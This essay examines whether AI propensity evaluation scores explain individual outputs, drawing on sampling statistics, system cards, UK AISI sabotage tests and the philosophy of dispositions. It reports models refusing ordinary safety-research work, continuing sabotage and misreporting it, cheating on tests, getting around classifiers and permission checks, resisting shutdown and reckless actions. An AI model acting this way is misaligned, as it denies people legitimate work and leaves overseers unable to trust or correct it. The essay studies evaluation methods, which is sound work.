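# Do Propensity Evaluations Explain What an AI Model Says, or Only How Often It Says It?

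## What a propensity score is, and what it would mean to explain one output

A propensity evaluation tests what an AI model tends to do, rather than what it is able to do. Evaluators put a language model through many situations and count how often it shows a particular behavior, such as refusing a request, flattering a user, or deliberately spoiling a piece of work. They usually report the count as a percentage. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes run their own. Companies that have signed the European Union's code of practice on the safety of general-purpose AI must also describe their models' propensities to the regulator.

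People often use the results of propensity evaluations to explain what a model did. If a coding agent deletes a user's files and somebody asks why, the answer is that the model tends to be reckless. That answer might give the reason for the deletion, or it might only group the deletion with similar events. Philosophers have long faced the same problem with the explanation that a glass broke because it was fragile, and some of their work applies here. But much of the dispute depends on simpler facts about where outputs come from and how evaluators calculate a percentage from them.

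### How a model produces an output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text it computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, and a fixed formula turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to one. If $z_i$ is the number for token $i$, the probability that token $i$ comes next is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, which the operator sets. Software then draws one token at random according to the probabilities, a step called sampling, and adds it to the text. The model computes new probabilities for the next position. An output, meaning one response or action on one occasion, can take thousands of draws.

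Suppose a reply so far reads "Your poem is", and at a temperature of 1 the model assigns 60% to "promising", 20% to "superb" and 20% to "uneven". One time in five, the software draws "superb". The model then computes the rest of the reply from text that includes that word, so the rest will mostly be consistent with it. Somebody who sends the same poem to the same model a minute later may get careful criticism instead. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of "superb" drops to about 9%, and as the temperature approaches zero, the software picks "promising" every time.

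A model computes the probability of each token from the text before it, and the probability of a reply is the product of its token probabilities. Adding up the probabilities of every reply that overpraises the poem would give the exact probability that the model flatters on this prompt. There are too many such replies to add up, so evaluators sample some replies and count how many overpraise the poem.

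### From a behaviour to a percentage

A hypothetical evaluation of flattery, which researchers usually call sycophancy, might define an output as flattering if it praises a piece of work well beyond what a competent critic would. The evaluators also need rules for borderline cases, such as "superb, though the metre limps", and two teams with different rules will get different scores from identical outputs.

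Next they write scenarios, here 200 prompts in which a user shares a poem, an essay or a business plan and asks for an opinion. Small choices of wording can matter a lot. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reported a test in which Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 had an obvious way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, where a run is one complete recorded sequence of a model's outputs on a task. The rate fell to 7% with one extra line at the top of the prompt, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same line, the older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

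Then the evaluators have to fix the system under test. A score belongs to one snapshot of the model's weights together with a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), a set of tools, a temperature, an allowance for reasoning and whatever safeguards are switched on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company's report on its tests before release, describes two cases in which the system tested differed from its label. Both involved prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. In the first, the security firm Gray Swan discovered that some runs it had labelled "without thinking" for earlier cards had used thinking, because a default setting had changed. In the second, attacks on Fable 5.1 in a coding test succeeded in 9.26% of attempts, but a safety classifier had handed most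 of the requests to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, which served 95% of those that got a valid response. No attack succeeded among the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, so it would be wrong to explain any of the successful attacks by Fable 5.1's weakness to injection.

With the system fixed, the evaluators sample several outputs per prompt, because one output reveals little about the probabilities behind it. Ten outputs for each of the 200 prompts makes 2,000. Few teams have enough people to read them all, so a second language model usually grades them using written instructions, and people check some of its grades.

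Say the grader marks 600 outputs as flattering. If $k_i$ is the number of flattering outputs among the ten for prompt $i$, the propensity score is

$$S = \frac{1}{200}\sum_{i=1}^{200}\frac{k_i}{10} = \frac{600}{2000} = 30\%$$

Replies to the same prompt tend to resemble one another, so the 95% margin of error is larger than the roughly two percentage points it would be for 2,000 independent outputs. In the extreme case, where each prompt either always or never draws flattery, the margin is over six points, the same as for 200 independent outputs, and the 30% figure alone would not show that the prompts differed so much. The score also depends on what the evaluators count. In the prompt-injection test just described, the attacker had 200 tries at each of 40 scenarios. Anthropic reported that 9.26% of attempts succeeded and that 31 of the 40 scenarios had at least one success.

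### Propensity and capability

A capability evaluation uses much the same methods to find out whether a model can do something. Evaluators coax the model, give it better tools and let it retry, because a failure may only mean that they haven't tried hard enough, whereas one clean success at a difficult task is strong evidence that the model can do it. A propensity evaluation measures the model's usual conduct, which coaxing may change. Capability and propensity can differ, since a model might be very good at sabotage and never commit it, or might attempt it often but clumsily. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 separates the two, with one section headed "Internal codebase sabotage propensity" and another headed "Sabotage capability evaluations".

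In practice, a propensity score can also reflect a lack of ability. A model that can't tell a weak poem from a strong one will call some weak poems superb by mistake, and the grader will see the same praise. That praise is flattery in the ordinary sense only if the model would have rated the poem correctly when nobody's feelings were involved. Evaluators can check this, for instance by asking the model to rank the same poems with no author present. If they skip the check, the 30% mixes flattery with poor judgment, and anyone who cites it to explain the praise may identify the wrong fault.

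### Three questions about one poem

A user shows this model a weak poem, and it replies that the poem is superb. The user sends the poem to a magazine, gets a blunt rejection, and asks a friend why the model praised it. The friend, who has read the evaluation, answers that the model flatters people 30% of the time.

The user could be asking three different questions, which are easy to confuse. The first is why the model flatters so often. This question is about a rate, and the answer probably lies in training. For example, if the people who rated the model's practice answers liked praise, training would have raised the probability of praise across a wide range of prompts.

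If two developers hired the same raters, the raters' taste can't explain why one developer's model flatters more than the other's, which scores 10% on the same test. The explanation has to be something that differs between the two models. Developers often report comparisons like this. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that sycophancy had markedly improved since Sonnet 4.6, while "wet blanket" responses (overly discouraging or moralizing ones) had become slightly more common.

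Possible explanations of why the model flattered *this user* on this occasion include the poem itself, the user's remark that it was written for a dying parent, a system prompt that calls for warmth, the computation inside the model, and the random sampling that produced the word "superb". If the user had asked ten times, perhaps four of the replies would have been flattering and six not, while the model's score would have been 30% throughout. An explanation of the one reply has to account for this variation.

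The friend's answer gave a rate, but the user most likely wanted to know about the one occasion. Opinions differ on whether the answer helps with that. Some hold that a score only summarises how often a model does something, so citing it groups the output with 600 others like it and leaves open why it occurred. Others regard a propensity as a real property of the model, which the score measures and which caused the output. Still others take the propensity to be a disposition, a property defined by what its bearer would do in given circumstances. They hold that naming it does explain the output, but not as a further cause beside the model's computations.

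### The UK sabotage evaluations

AI companies increasingly use their own models to help with research, including safety research. A model that quietly did this work badly could leave later models less safe. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built evaluations to check for this. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and three Anthropic models: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5.

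They built the test on Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model, the evaluator, writes the user's messages to another, the target, and makes up the results of the target's tool calls. To make the simulation more convincing, they imitated the prompts and tools of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as if a version of it were working inside Anthropic. In every scenario, the target had to improve, change or monitor an AI model, and had chances to do the job badly on purpose. The scenarios varied in the aim of the research, the method, whether the target was working on its own replacement or on a different model, and whether it worked alone or with a user.

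The evaluator could also roll a conversation back and try another approach, so one scenario might have several branches. The team therefore reported results for the last branch, for any branch, and as an average over branches.

The team found no confirmed sabotage. The grading model flagged a small share of conversations, but human reviewers read a sample of these and judged every one a false alarm, mostly because the target had a reasonable justification for a less than ideal step. The team did find that Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 snapshot often refused to take part in safety research. Opus 4.1 refused much less often, and the team saw no similar pattern in GPT-5.

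Souly and colleagues could partly explain why the two models refused so often because they varied the circumstances of the test, which a single percentage could not have done. Refusals depended on the aim of the research. The models refused work such as reducing self-preservation in AI models far more often than work on improving mathematics performance. Removing the threat of replacement had no effect on the overall refusal rate.

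The team also ran into refusals in their own work when one researcher asked Claude Code to alter transcripts so that models under test would report being in real use. Sonnet 4.5 refused at first, then complied after the researcher added a file explaining why the research mattered. The Opus 4.5 snapshot refused even with the file. The Sonnet 4.5 case comes closer to an explanation of one output, because the file may have changed the response. The evidence is still weak, because sampling is random and Sonnet 4.5 might have complied on a second try without the file.

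UK AISI then expanded the test in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, running 297 scenarios on pre-release snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, along with the older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It again found no model that started sabotage unprompted, and the two newest models almost never refused. The institute also added a second test, in which a separate model wrote the beginning of a sabotage attempt. The institute cut this off at various points, and the model under test had to continue as if the history were its own.

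| Model | Sabotage started unprompted | Sabotage actively continued |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | none found | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none found | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | none found | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | none found | 0% |

When Mythos Preview continued and the history contained reasoning about sabotage, what it told the user about the work differed from its own reasoning in 65% of cases. The rate was 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and UK AISI does not know why.

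Mythos Preview therefore has no single score for sabotage. It scored zero for starting sabotage and 7% for continuing it, and the institute calls the link between the two unclear. A model that readily continues sabotage may or may not be more likely to start it in some situation that nobody tested.

Scores of zero also need careful interpretation. Souly and colleagues warn that a model could have a propensity to sabotage and still pass, because it might act only when it was confident of escaping notice or when some untested trigger appeared. In the later round, every model could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use when asked. The warning is sensible, and it shows that the evaluators treat the score as evidence of a propensity, not as the propensity itself. If a propensity were just the frequency observed in the test, a model that scored zero could not have one. The propensity might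 be a property of the model, or it might only be the model's behaviour in situations the evaluators haven't tried.

### Scores in regulation and in system cards

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025; GPAI stands for general-purpose AI) also uses the word in two ways. This chapter of the code applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the Commission's page about the code. Appendix 1.3.2 says that model propensities "encompass inclinations or tendencies of a model to exhibit some behaviours or patterns". It gives ten examples, including discriminatory bias, "lawlessness", power-seeking and collusion with other AI systems. Capabilities are listed separately, and some entries on the two lists correspond. For example, the capabilities list includes the capability to manipulate or deceive, and the propensities list includes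 the tendency to use capabilities in such harmful ways. The propensities list also includes "Lack of performance reliability", which is odd, since reliability has at least as much to do with what a model can do.

The drafters list propensities among the potential sources of systemic risk, and their glossary defines a source as a factor that "alone or in combination with other factors might give rise to" such risk. That language is causal, whereas a tendency to exhibit patterns could be only a frequency. However, the drafters were almost certainly not trying to settle a metaphysical question.

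Companies that sign must describe each model's propensities in a report to the EU's AI Office and update the report if a material change in those propensities undermines the case that the risks are acceptable. They must also attach at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so the regulator sees some individual outputs as well as the averages.

System cards mostly report propensities as comparisons between models. Anthropic wrote in its September 2026 card that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorization "somewhat more readily than Opus 5", and that it invents inputs and falsely claims to have finished tasks "less often than previous models". The alignment section draws on tens of thousands of targeted test transcripts, of which experts read hundreds, mostly from the final snapshot of the model. Monitoring of internal use also caught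 Mythos 5.1 getting around safety classifiers and permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of cases, and Anthropic described these actions as "aimed at completing the user's task rather than pursuing any independent goal". That description is a claim about why the outputs occurred, and it doesn't follow from how rare they were.

The next card, for Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, uses the word "propensity" in a section title. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that follows the card's numbering, lists section 6.4.9 as "Propensity to Publish Harmful Content to Public Package Registries". One score in that card includes a claim about causes. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states went through each transcript, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10 for awareness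 of being tested. A score of 6 or more meant that the readouts linked this awareness to a concrete choice by the model, and 43% of transcripts scored that high. That percentage counts the judge's decisions about what influenced the model in each transcript, so it can be no more reliable than those decisions.

Companies also weigh propensities when they judge risk. In an April 2026 risk document on Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a "willingness to perform misaligned actions in service of completing difficult tasks" and concluded that "this propensity" did not make significantly harmful actions much more likely. A rate may be enough for a forecast like that, if future situations resemble the tested ones.

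Explaining a particular incident takes more than a propensity score. After a serious incident, the European Commission's code requires a report with a root cause analysis, covering the outputs that led to the harm and the factors that contributed to them, such as the inputs. Patterns found in monitoring after release, such as near misses, are a separate item in the report. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of several cybersecurity incidents involving Claude models. It identified two recurring problems: biased reasoning about whether the model was on the real internet, and recklessness, defined as "a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task". The company added that earlier system cards had described milder forms of both. Recklessness was thus both a tendency that earlier testing had found and part of the company's account of what went wrong.

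## The view that a score only summarises how often a model does something

Someone who thinks a propensity score is only a summary would accept that tests had found recklessness in Anthropic's models, but would object to citing it as a reason for the 2026 cybersecurity incidents. On this view, "the model is reckless" means that reckless actions were observed often. A company can plan around that, but it doesn't explain why any of those actions occurred.

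### Trait words as tallies

Psychologists debated this question about people before it was asked about AI models. In *The Act Frequency Approach to Personality*, Buss and Craik (1983) proposed that calling Mary arrogant means that she performed many arrogant acts over some period, compared with a norm. They built on the philosopher Stuart Hampshire, who held that a word like "generous" summarises the trend of someone's conduct so far. On his view, one lapse doesn't refute the description, and people who disagree about someone's character can only weigh one set of actual incidents against another.

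Their method looks a lot like a propensity evaluation. To study dominance, they asked students to think of the most dominant people they knew and list things those people had done. They reduced the answers to 100 acts, and a panel of judges rated how good an example of dominance each one was. Forbidding somebody to leave the room was among the most typical acts, and walking ahead of everybody else was among the least. Individual judges agreed only weakly (0.20 on average), but the pooled ratings of all 79 were highly reliable (0.95). A person's dominance is then a tally of such acts over, say, a week. In a propensity evaluation, the grading rules correspond to the judges' ratings, and the propensity score corresponds to the tally.

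Buss and Craik compared a dominant person with a brittle glass. When the glass shatters, the cause lies in its molecular structure. When a dominant person takes charge after an accident, the cause might lie in genes or social roles. They argued that the disposition does not explain its own manifestation in either case, so they rejected statements like "She issued the command because she is dominant". They knew that some philosophers, such as David Armstrong, identified brittleness with the molecular bonding itself, which would make it a cause, but they preferred to keep describing regularities in conduct separate from explaining them. A count of past acts could still support forecasts "on actuarial grounds", just as an insurer can predict next year's claims without knowing why each driver crashed.

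### Two models with the same score

The case is stronger for AI models than for people because it can rest on arithmetic. Suppose two models both score 30% on the 200-prompt flattery test. Model A flatters with probability 0.3 on every prompt, while Model B always flatters on 60 of the prompts and never on the other 140.

Let $y$ be 1 if an output is flattering and 0 if it isn't, and let $p$ be the probability of flattery on the prompt that produced it. The variance of $y$ splits into two parts:

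$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \mathbb{E}[p(1-p)] + \mathrm{Var}(p)$$

The term $\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]$ measures how much outputs vary across repeats of the same prompt, and $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ measures how much $p$ varies between prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applied this standard decomposition to tests of language models, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the two parts prediction noise and data noise. Models A and B both have a total variance of 0.21. Model A's comes entirely from repetition, because $p$ is always 0.3 ($0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$), while Model B's comes entirely from differences between prompts, because $p$ is either 0 or 1 ($0.3 - 0.3^2 = 0.21$).

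| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity score | 30% | 30% |
| Variance from repeating a prompt | 0.21 | 0 |
| Variance between prompts | 0 | 0.21 |
| Chance that a second reply flatters, if the first did | 30% | 100% |
| 95% margin of error (200 prompts, ten outputs each) | ±2.0 points | ±6.4 points |

The total variances must match, because any yes-or-no behaviour with a rate of 30% has a variance of 0.21. An evaluator who takes one output per prompt can't tell the two models apart, however many prompts there are. With ten outputs per prompt, the difference is obvious. Model B flatters either all ten times or never on a given prompt, whereas Model A usually flatters about three times and would give no flattery on only about six of its 200 prompts.

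If Model A called the user's weak poem superb, the poem made no difference to the chance of flattery. The user was unlucky, and sending the message again would probably produce honest criticism. If Model B wrote the reply, it would praise the poem every time, and something in the message, perhaps the mention of a dying parent, separates it from the 70% of prompts that never draw flattery. The best argument for the view is that the friend who cites the 30% would give the same answer in both cases, even though the explanations are quite different.

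The error bar differs too. With $K$ outputs on each of $n$ prompts, Miller's analysis gives the variance of the score as

$$\mathrm{Var}(S) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p) + \mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]/K}{n}$$

Raising $K$ shrinks Model A's margin of error but not Model B's. Model B's 6.4-point margin only matters, though, if we want to generalise to other prompts of the same sort. For these 200 prompts, its score has no sampling error, because a second test would produce exactly 600 flattering outputs again.

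Lowering the temperature doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the test asks for a one-word verdict, and Model A assigns a probability of 30% to the flattering word and 70% to an honest one. At a temperature of zero it would output the honest word every time, and its score would fall from 30% to 0% with no change to the weights. Model B would still score 30%. Miller works through an intermediate case in which a model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At a temperature of zero, each chance becomes either 0 or 1, and the variance between questions triples.

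### How often the same prompt gets a different answer

Real models are mixtures of A and B. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models 20 times each, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18–28% of requests received more than one label across the 20 responses. When only the seed varied, at a temperature of 1, 12.6–23.6% did. At a temperature of zero, 4.9–12% still did, which Larsen attributes to hardware rounding differences and inconsistent grading.

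Most requests therefore got the pattern of responses they would get from Model B, and a minority got a pattern closer to Model A's. That minority was concentrated in certain topics. Of 112 requests about copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 responses shared a label, but none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. One request for copyrighted content drew two refusals, 11 partial answers and seven full ones. An average, such as Llama 3.1 8B's 83% refusal rate, describes neither group well. These models are small and old, so the exact figures may not hold for the best current systems.

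More recently, *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models for flattery, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations where a simulated user sends five messages and pushes for agreement. A judging model decides whether the assistant gave in or overpraised. When the team ran 100 of these scenarios three times with each of three assistants, only 49–62% of the scenarios got the same verdict every time. But the overall failure rates moved by just 3–5 points, and the ranking of the three assistants never changed.

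If every scenario had the same chance $p$ of failure, as with Model A, three runs would agree with probability $1 - 3p(1-p)$. The eight models' failure rates under an ordinary system prompt ran from 26% to 64%, which would give agreement of 25–42%. Model B would give 100%. At 49–62%, the assistants fell between the two, and closer to Model A than Larsen's models did. Some of the disagreement must come from the simulated user, which words its messages differently each time. Still, as one would expect of a good summary, the totals barely moved even though the verdicts on four or five scenarios in ten changed.

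Longer tasks seem to make this worse. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured what share of each model's total error varied from sample to sample rather than staying consistent, taking at least 30 samples per question for most tests. On a simple squared-error version of this measure, with flattery as the error, Model A would score 0.7 and Model B would score 0. For every frontier model they tested, the share rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Claude Sonnet 4, asked about being disconnected, gave a different response in nearly every sample. If the pattern holds for current agents, which work for much longer, a percentage will often be a poor guide to what an agent does on a particular run.

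A score also combines different kinds of behaviour. Pulipaka and colleagues count a conversation as sycophantic if it breaks any of seven rules. Across the models, 33% of the scenarios led to an unjustified change of position under pressure, 18% to a lopsided reading of the evidence, and 16% to praise or blame out of proportion. A model that abandons a correct medical claim and a model that overpraises a poem can get the same mark. The scenarios are also deliberately difficult. The team wrote two candidates for each slot and kept the one that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash failed. Gemini 3.8 Flash's 64.4% failure rate on these scenarios therefore doesn't show that it flatters 64.4% of its ordinary users.

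### Explaining an output with a number that includes it

A flattery score of 30% can't explain why the model flattered in any one of the 600 flattering replies in the hypothetical test. The explanation would be circular, because that reply is one of the outputs that make the score 30%. If the reply had been honest, the score would have been 29.95%. The reply is counted in the score, but the score didn't cause it. The complaint resembles the old joke that opium makes people sleepy because of its "dormitive virtue", although a dormitive virtue isn't calculated by counting how often people fall asleep.

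More sophisticated statistics may still only summarise how often a model does something. Some evaluators fit a latent variable, a quantity that can't be observed directly and is inferred from the pattern of responses. In item response theory, which comes from educational testing, software assigns each model an ability and each question a difficulty, choosing the values that best fit the record of successes and failures. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, object that explaining the results with these values is circular if the values come only from the results. A question is rated difficult because models fail it, and its difficulty is then used to explain why they fail.

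Voudouris and colleagues compare ordinary benchmark scores to taking the temperature of a cup of tea with whatever is at hand: unlabelled glass tubes, a piece of chocolate, two people's hands. Five of the eight indicators react, so the tea's temperature is recorded as 62.5%. That number would tend to be higher for hotter tea, but it would also change if somebody swapped the chocolate for butter. Voudouris and colleagues think propensities are real properties of models that the usual tests fail to measure, so they don't hold the summary view.

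The circularity argument strictly applies only to outputs in the test. The user's poem was not among the 200 prompts, so the score doesn't include the reply that misled the user. The friend can truthfully say that similar replies were common in the test. That is a reason to have expected flattery, which is useful to know before sending a poem to a magazine, but it doesn't explain why the model gave this reply.

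### Differences between models and processes inside one

Even if the score measures something real, that thing may not operate inside the AI model when it writes a reply. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) makes this point using the claim that Einstein could not have come up with $E = mc^2$ without his extraordinary intelligence. The claim treats intelligence as a cause at work in Einstein, but the usual statistical models of intelligence come from comparing people. They can support the conclusion that people who differ in intelligence will differ in their answers, but they don't describe how any one person arrives at an answer.

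Borsboom and colleagues argue that imagining Einstein with less intelligence does not show that his intelligence caused him to pass the test. Saying he would have failed with the intelligence of a fruit fly is, they reply, only a disguised comparison between humans and fruit flies. Inferring a cause within each individual from a difference between individuals is the fallacy of division. Height is different, because giving Einstein platform shoes would get him to the upper shelves just as well as sending a taller person would. Nobody had shown that intelligence works like that.

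The same problem arises when comparing two AI models that score 30% and 10% for flattery. The first model's greater sycophancy may explain why a company that switches to it gets more praise in its feedback. But one model might flatter because it can't recognise a weak poem, and another because it says whatever the user hopes to hear. Both would be scored on the same scale, but a score on that scale wouldn't correspond to any single process.

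The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected that a latent variable can't be a cause in a population without being a cause for at least one member of it. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, answered that a position on such a variable is relative, like a place in a race. Finishing first got Vincenzo Nibali the yellow jersey in the 2014 Tour de France, but he could have come second because he rode more slowly or because somebody else rode faster. Likewise, a model could become unusually sycophantic with no change in its own outputs, because its competitors released blunter models. Borsboom thought this reading was consistent but unsatisfying, because under it a search for the genes for intelligence, for example, makes no sense. Researchers who look inside a model for the source of its sycophancy would be just as dissatisfied.

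In one respect AI models are easier to study than people. The 2003 paper contains a human version of Models A and B. If 70% of the people at some level of intelligence answer a question correctly, each of them may have a 70% chance of doing so, or 70% may be certain to get it right and 30% certain to get it wrong. Borsboom and colleagues called the matter untestable, because a psychologist would have to ask the same person repeatedly and wipe their memory each time. Language models are routinely tested this way because, as Wang points out, a model can produce independent answers to the same question, whereas people can't completely forget their previous thoughts. Repeated sampling therefore establishes a fact about one model on one prompt, without any comparison to other models. It doesn't reveal the process behind that fact, but the old scepticism about traits shouldn't be applied to AI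 unchanged.

### Lessons from ape language

Evaluators go furthest beyond their counts when they claim that a model schemes, or covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers didn't intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee named Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and counted the signs. One 16-sign "sentence" consisted of repeated demands for an orange, and Terrace found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

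Summerfield and colleagues, who work at UK AISI, found similar weaknesses in the evidence for scheming. In one popular story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to get past a test meant to block bots, but a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and done the browsing. Many studies lacked a control condition and showed only that a model sometimes fell short of perfect behaviour, which randomness alone could produce. Summerfield's team accepted that OpenAI's o3 had often tried to rewrite the board in a study of cheating at chess. But the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks, even though these may just be bad moves.

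Summerfield and colleagues also complained of weak theory. In some experiments, researchers tell a model to achieve a goal at all costs and also to shut itself down, then report that it sometimes resists shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggested testing the same conflict with desserts. A model told to recommend one dessert may waver in the same way when it learns that another is better, but nobody would call that a threat to humanity. They added that an actor who plays a gangster convincingly doesn't reveal a wish to hurt people.

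They advise anyone who publishes a striking example to report how often the behaviour occurred and in what circumstances. Buss and Craik would have advised the same, and it was counting that discredited the ape-language project. They also want control conditions and an explicit theory of the latent variables that settle a conflict between goals, and they say plainly that they aren't ruling scheming out. Their argument therefore supports a weaker claim than the summary view, which is that a count justifies a claim about inner causes only after somebody has excluded the more mundane explanations. UK AISI's sabotage tests partly did this by varying the purpose of the research and removing the threat of replacement.

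### What the view would accept as an explanation

Anyone who rejects propensities as explanations should have a better kind of explanation in mind. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes mechanistic explanations, which identify the parts of a system, what each part does, and how their organisation produces the behaviour, as when someone opens a clock and watches the gears. The paper contrasts these with models that only redescribe the behaviour and with explanations that place it under a known regularity. "It flatters 30% of the time" describes a loose regularity.

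To find a mechanism, a researcher has to intervene by altering one part of the model, keeping the rest fixed, and checking whether the output changes or becomes less likely. Reading information out of the model's internal activity is not enough, because the model may not use that information. Millière and Buckner imagine throwing block letters into a pond and working out the word from the ripples, which wouldn't show that the pond uses the word. With the poem, a researcher might find activity that tracks the dying parent, suppress it, and see whether "superb" becomes less probable. If it did, the author would have learned something about the cause of the praise that a percentage can't provide.

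Millière and Buckner also warn against the opposite mistake, which they call the Re-description Fallacy. A model is only predicting the next token whether it praises a poem or criticises it harshly, so that fact can't explain why it praised a particular poem. A sceptic about propensities therefore can't simply point to the token probabilities to explain the praise.

The demand for a mechanism may be too strict, though. When Pulipaka and colleagues added a system prompt telling the models to put accuracy first, GPT-6-Astra's failure rate dropped from 27.4% to 3.1%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 64.4% to 7.4%. By the interventionist standard, the system prompt causally affects how often these models flatter, and the researchers didn't need to look inside the models to show it. Voudouris and colleagues also hold that one can show that circumstances cause a behaviour without knowing the mechanism.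 A defender of the summary view can accept all this and still say that the experiment identified the prompt, not the propensity, as the cause of the change in score.

### Prompts that nobody has sent

The view also has trouble explaining why evaluators report margins of error. If 600 of 2,000 outputs are flattering, 30% is an exact summary of those outputs and needs no margin. Evaluators report one because they treat their prompts as a sample from a much larger population, an assumption that Miller states openly. Borsboom and colleagues make the general point that an estimate only makes sense if there is a true value it could differ from. Anybody who writes "30%, plus or minus six" is therefore making a claim about prompts that nobody has sent, which goes beyond summarising past outputs. The warning by Souly and colleagues about scores of zero was also a claim about unsent prompts.

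The natural repair is to define a propensity as the rate over all prompts of a certain kind, sent or unsent. This would still be only a rate, but the defender would have to say which prompts count and rely on facts about what the model *would* do, and people usually define dispositions by such facts. Forecasts raise a similar difficulty. Buss and Craik allowed them on actuarial grounds, but an actuary needs some reason to think that next year's drivers will resemble this year's. The obvious reason to expect an AI model to keep behaving as it has is that its weights haven't changed, which is a fact about the model rather than its outputs.

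The charge of circularity is easier to answer. An evaluator can calculate the score from 100 of the prompts and use it to predict the rate on the other 100. The prediction could fail, because the outputs from the second 100 played no part in calculating the score. Successful prediction on quite different tasks would be more impressive, but the evidence that scores can do this is mixed.

But a score can predict how often a model does something without explaining why. With Model B, a score from half the prompts would usually predict the rate on the other half to within about 13 points. An evaluator could make that prediction without knowing which poems trigger the behaviour, and so could not tell the author why this one did.

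## The view that a propensity is a property of the model that causes its outputs

A model's score on one half of a test can predict its score on the other half because the same model answered both. Some philosophers and evaluators think that the model also has a lasting property, sycophancy, that causes its flattering replies and is reflected in the score. If they are right, "it praised your poem because it is sycophantic" is an ordinary causal explanation, like "the shelf fell because the screws were rusty". Whether they are right depends on what kind of property a propensity is, which philosophers have mostly studied using the example of fragile glasses.

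### Fragile glasses, live wires and styrofoam

A fragile glass can stand in a cupboard for fifty years without breaking, so its fragility can't be a summary of its past. Most philosophers connect it with what the glass would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) starts from the simple conditional analysis, on which an object has the disposition to do $M$ in circumstances $C$ if and only if it would do $M$ if $C$ came about. On this analysis, a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if struck, and the breaking is called the manifestation of its fragility.

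The philosopher C. B. Martin found a counterexample involving a dead electrical wire. A device called an electro-fink is attached to the wire, detects when a conductor is about to touch it, and instantly makes the wire live. The wire would conduct electricity if a conductor touched it, so by the analysis it is live, even though it is actually dead. The device can also work in reverse, making a live wire go dead just before a conductor touches it, so that by the analysis the wire is dead when it is actually live.

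In other counterexamples, the object's disposition doesn't change, but something else interferes with the outcome. A glass in thick packing is still fragile, but it wouldn't break if struck, because the packing masks its fragility. David Lewis imagined a styrofoam dish that makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a person nearby who hates styrofoam and tears apart any dish that makes that sound. The dish isn't fragile, but it mimics fragility because it would break if struck.

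AI companies build finks and masks on purpose. In Anthropic's prompt-injection test of Claude Fable 5.1, a classifier acted as a fink by sending most of the requests to a different model, much as the reversed device cuts the current before the touch. A filter that deletes harmful replies after the model has written them is a mask. A user who tells a model to call a poem superb, however bad it is, will get praise that mimics sycophancy.

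Lewis revised the analysis to require that the object have an intrinsic property $B$ such that, if $C$ came about and the object kept $B$ for long enough, $C$ and $B$ would together cause $M$. The live wire meets this condition because it has free electrons, even if the device would remove them in time. The packed glass is still a counterexample, since it would keep its molecular structure and not break. Lewis answered that people can say more specifically that the glass has the disposition to break when struck *without packing*. Some philosophers defend the simple analysis in the same way.

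David Manley and Ryan Wasserman wanted an account of dispositions that allows for degrees, since one glass can be more fragile than another. They proposed that an object is disposed to do $M$ when $C$ holds if it would do $M$ in a suitable proportion of the fully detailed cases in which $C$ holds. That is close to a propensity score over every possible prompt. A familiar difficulty is that there are infinitely many cases, so somebody has to decide how much each one counts. Evaluators who write 200 prompts make that decision, perhaps unintentionally, when they choose which prompts to include.

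### Armstrong's shortcut

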